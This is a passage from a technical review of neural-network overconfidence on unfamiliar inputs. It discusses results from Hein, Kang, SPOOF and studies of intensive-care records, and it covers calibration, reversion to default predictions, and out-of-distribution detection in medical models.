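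Developers can attach ProoD's detector to an existing classifier without retraining it. For a classifier trained with outlier exposure, adding the detector left accuracy unchanged and gave a guaranteed AUROC of 0.447 on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.461 when the classifier was trained with the detector in place.

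## How well the limit describes realistic unfamiliar inputs

Every real input is a finite distance from the training data. Pixel values have a maximum, and a language model takes as input tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, replacing each with a stored list of numbers. If the text also has a maximum length, there are finitely many possible inputs, so the logit gap has a maximum too. Users of such models cannot supply the distant points that the theorems about rays describe.

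An image can be scaled up only so far before its pixel values leave the valid range. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Uniform noise of this size has a length of about 32, and plain white, the longest valid image, has a length of about 55, so no valid image is more than 1.73 times as long as uniform noise. But the ordinary colour-image networks that Hein and colleagues tested typically reached 99.9% confidence only when the input was scaled by a factor of 8.1 to 28.1.

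### Noise inside the valid range

Even after Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise back to valid pixel values, normally trained networks gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images. Growth along a ray explains only part of this, because at CIFAR-10's median scaling factor of 8.1, the clipped noise is only 1.66 times as long as the original and is rotated about 26 degrees towards plain white. The change in direction probably matters more than the extra length. The clipped images also resemble one another. At the house-number network's median factor of 28.1, about 96% of the pixel values are 1 and any two images are only about 9 degrees apart, so running 10,000 trials is close to testing a single image many times.

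The digit network provides better evidence. Its median factor of 1.5 turns only a third of the pixels white, so the clipped images still vary a lot, and the network's confidence exceeded 95% on 98.7% of them.

### Predictions that return to a default

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards a constant. This constant was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. For cross-entropy, that solution gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so with ten equally common classes every probability is 0.1.

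They trained convolutional networks on seven image collections and DistilBERT, a small language transformer, on product reviews.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial corruptions of varying strength |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS, one set of living things and one of objects | Other subclasses of the same classes |
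| Skin lesion images | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace portraits | Blurred portraits |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

Some networks minimised cross-entropy, others minimised the squared error of predicted rewards, and those for the skin lesions and portraits maximised the likelihood of the true value under the mean and standard deviation they predicted.

To score how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant solution. For cross-entropy with K equally common classes, this distance is log K minus the prediction's entropy. With ten classes, it is 2.30 when the network is completely certain, 1.99 when it gives one class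 a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest equally among the others, and 0 when it gives all classes the same probability.

The distance fell as the unfamiliarity score rose, and this trend was fairly consistent across data sets, losses and architectures. Networks that predicted a standard deviation gave larger values for unfamiliar images, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

The evidence has three limitations. The score cannot exceed 1, so it measures how easily a classifier can separate two data sets, not how far apart they are. Every test input was a valid image or text, so the experiments did not test inputs far out along a ray. Kang and colleagues also kept only the Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the constant.

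The confidence that Hein and colleagues measured on unscaled images shows the same pattern. These are the averages for their normally trained digit network.

| Images | Confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Test digits | 0.991 | |
| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.883 |
| Clothing | 0.654 | 0.972 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.492 | 0.996 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.463 | 0.998 |
| Worst image near the noise | 1.000 | 0.031 |

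Confidence falls as the images look less like digits, though images found by a deliberate search bring it back to 1. The CIFAR-10 network would have a confidence of 0.1 if it reverted completely to the default, but its average confidence on four collections of other photographs fell less than a quarter of the way to that level.

Designers can use this tendency by making the default a cautious action. Kang and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the average reward for choosing any particular label is −3.5, so a model that predicts rewards and falls back on these averages will decline. In their tests, such models declined more often as the images became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never declined.

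### Shrinking features and growing inputs

Kang and colleagues trace the reversion to the sizes of the network's internal features. Training makes each weight matrix respond strongly to the few combinations of features that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar image produces features that lie partly outside these combinations, so the next layer receives a weaker signal, and the loss compounds with depth. If each of five layers passes on 80% as much signal as it does for a training input, 33% remains at the end. With no biases, a two-class logit gap of 6 would then shrink to 2, and confidence would fall from 0.998 to 0.88.

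As the signal fades, the biases determine more of the output. To see what the biases produce alone, Kang and colleagues set the signal entering a late layer to zero and ran the remaining layers. The output closely matched the constant solution.

Their theory supports this account only in part. It covers deep ReLU networks without hidden biases, on inputs of length at most 1. One theorem shows that the output is small if, in some layer, an input's features have almost no component along one particular direction, but experiments are needed to check whether this holds for unfamiliar inputs. Another result shows that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This determines which class the bias favours but not how strongly.

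These findings are compatible with the theorem about overconfidence. The output of a ReLU network at tv is t·f₀(v) plus a bounded remainder that comes from the biases, where f₀ is the same network without biases. Scaling up an input increases t, while changing its content changes the direction v and often makes f₀(v) smaller. The remainder can dominate when t cannot grow much, but any nonzero difference between the classes' slopes eventually outweighs it if t grows without limit.

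For example, suppose a two-class network's logit gap grows by 5 per unit of length in a familiar direction and by 0.5 in an unfamiliar one, and the biases favour neither class. At length 1, the network's confidence is 0.993 on the familiar input and 0.622 on the unfamiliar one. Making the unfamiliar input ten times as long raises the network's confidence on it to 0.993 as well.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings differently. They restrict the claim that outputs diverge to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, since softmax probabilities cannot diverge and normalisation layers bound the activations. Neither fact explains the reversion, because softmax probabilities can move toward certainty as easily as toward uncertainty, and Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and no normalisation.

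### Measuring which case applies

The most informative measurement on a given shift is the size of the signal in the later layers. If φ is the list of features entering a layer with weights W, we compute

average of ‖Wφ‖² on the shifted inputs / average of ‖Wφ‖² on the training inputs.

A ratio below 1 in the later layers suggests that predictions are moving towards the default, and a ratio above 1 suggests they are moving away from it. The calculation requires no labels.

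The exceptions that Kang and colleagues found fit this rule. When they altered digits to mislead a classifier, the features grew in every layer and the predictions moved farther from the constant solution. The network that estimates ages from portraits fits the rule even more clearly. Blurring shrank its features and moved its predictions towards the default, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, enlarged the features and moved the predictions away. This may be because the network treated uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages for noisier faces.

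The ratio can still be misleading, because features may grow in a way that raises all the logits equally, which leaves confidence unchanged, and an average ratio below 1 can hide a few inputs with very large features. So it helps to look at the full distribution of ratios, the logit gaps, and the output the biases produce on their own.

### Recent tests of vision and language models

A short input vector can produce high confidence. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a black image, changed one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, and kept each change that raised a classifier's confidence in a chosen class. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 98.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with 1.3% of the pixels changed, and 99.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with 3.6% changed. If black is encoded as zero, the vector for such an image is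 at most about a fifth as long as the vector for a white one.

The same study revises an older result in which AlexNet seemed hard to fool with static. With about six times as many attempts per class, the median confidence rose from 26% to 99.9%. The new attack also worked on networks retrained with fooling images as an extra class, although it needed up to 150,000 attempts. Like the older fooling images, the new ones may still be rare in practice.

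*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Average confidence exceeded accuracy across model families and data sets. Larger models were generally more accurate but no better calibrated, and changing the prompt did not consistently help. The study estimated confidence by sampling several answers or asking the model to state a number, whereas the theorems concern the softmax probability. The results show that overconfidence persists in newer systems, but they do not link it to distance from the training data.

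### Inputs without a ceiling

Some models receive numbers with no natural maximum, or with one far above the training range. Examples are laboratory values, dates and physical sizes (the test proteins in the protein experiment had larger surface areas). Sensors usually have limits, but a reading can be well below the sensor's limit and still exceed everything in the training data.

In a control system, the model's own output can make this worse. Suppose a network reads a position x and outputs a correction u, and the next position is 1.2x − u. For positions up to 1, it has learned u = 0.5x, which shrinks x by 30% per step. Beyond 1, the slope of u is only 0.1, so the next position is 1.1x − 0.4. If a disturbance pushes x to 3, x shrinks back toward 0, but if it pushes x to 5, x grows to 5.1, then 5.21, and keeps growing.

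Medical tables are the best-documented case. A mistake in units can produce an extreme value. If a model was trained on glucose readings in mmol/L with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, an ordinary reading of 100 mg/dL entered without conversion would be about 31 standard deviations above the mean.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) simulated such errors in intensive-care records, using models that predicted death in hospital from 588 features. They multiplied one feature at a time by a factor of 10 to 10,000 and tested whether the models became more uncertain. Most became less uncertain, including ordinary ensembles and networks with temperature scaling. The later theorem of Ulmer and Cinà helps explain why. Among the neural models, the exceptions were an anchored ensemble and a Bayesian network that predicted deaths poorly.

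*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated the test with newer methods. The table shows the AUROC for telling original records from altered ones in eICU, a dataset from many American hospitals.

| Method | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, fully connected network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Confidence, residual network | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
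| Confidence, transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Feature distance, fully connected network | 0.685 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| Local density of the records | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |

At a factor of 1,000, the fully connected network was more confident about the altered record than the original in about 86% of pairs. Measuring the distance between the same network's features and those of the training classes detected the altered records well, because the growth that makes the softmax certain also moves the features away from familiar ones. A simple check of each feature's range would also catch many of these errors.

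Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the transformer's better results to attention, but the final normalisation in a standard transformer, which bounds the scores, could also explain them. In a two-dimensional example, the transformer's confidence rose in some directions away from the data and fell in others, so the architecture does not remove the problem.

Real differences between hospitals are harder to interpret. When a fully connected network trained on MIMIC-IV, another intensive-care collection, received eICU patients, its confidence detected them with an AUROC of 0.134, which means it was usually more confident about them than about MIMIC-IV patients. An autoencoder reached 0.998, so the two sets of records were easy to tell apart. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified. In-hospital mortality was 12.6% in MIMIC-IV and 6.8% in eICU, so a good model should more often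 be confident that an eICU patient will survive. In the earlier study, which used an older version of MIMIC, Ulmer and colleagues found that mortality predictions carried over well between the two collections.

Smaller shifts cause a different failure. For patients aged 70 or under, who were absent from the training data, the AUROC of confidence stayed close to 0.5, or chance, with every architecture that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested. Ulmer and colleagues' models also barely beat chance at recognising emergency admissions as unfamiliar. The failure mattered more there because the models were also worse at predicting death for these patients, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.85 in the general population. This can happen without any extreme input values, so the limit along a ray does not explain it.

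If a model that takes the date as an input stays in use, the date will eventually leave its training range. Hoffmann and Klein trained their Alzheimer's models on 942 observations made between 2005 and 2008. The later tests used 92 observations from 2016 to 2022 and 11 from 2023 to 2025, up to 17 years after the four-year training period ended. Hoffmann and Klein report that treating the last layer's weights as random substantially improved these long-term predictions. The size of the benefit for other patients remains uncertain, because there were only 103 later observations, all from people who had stayed in the study since its first phase.
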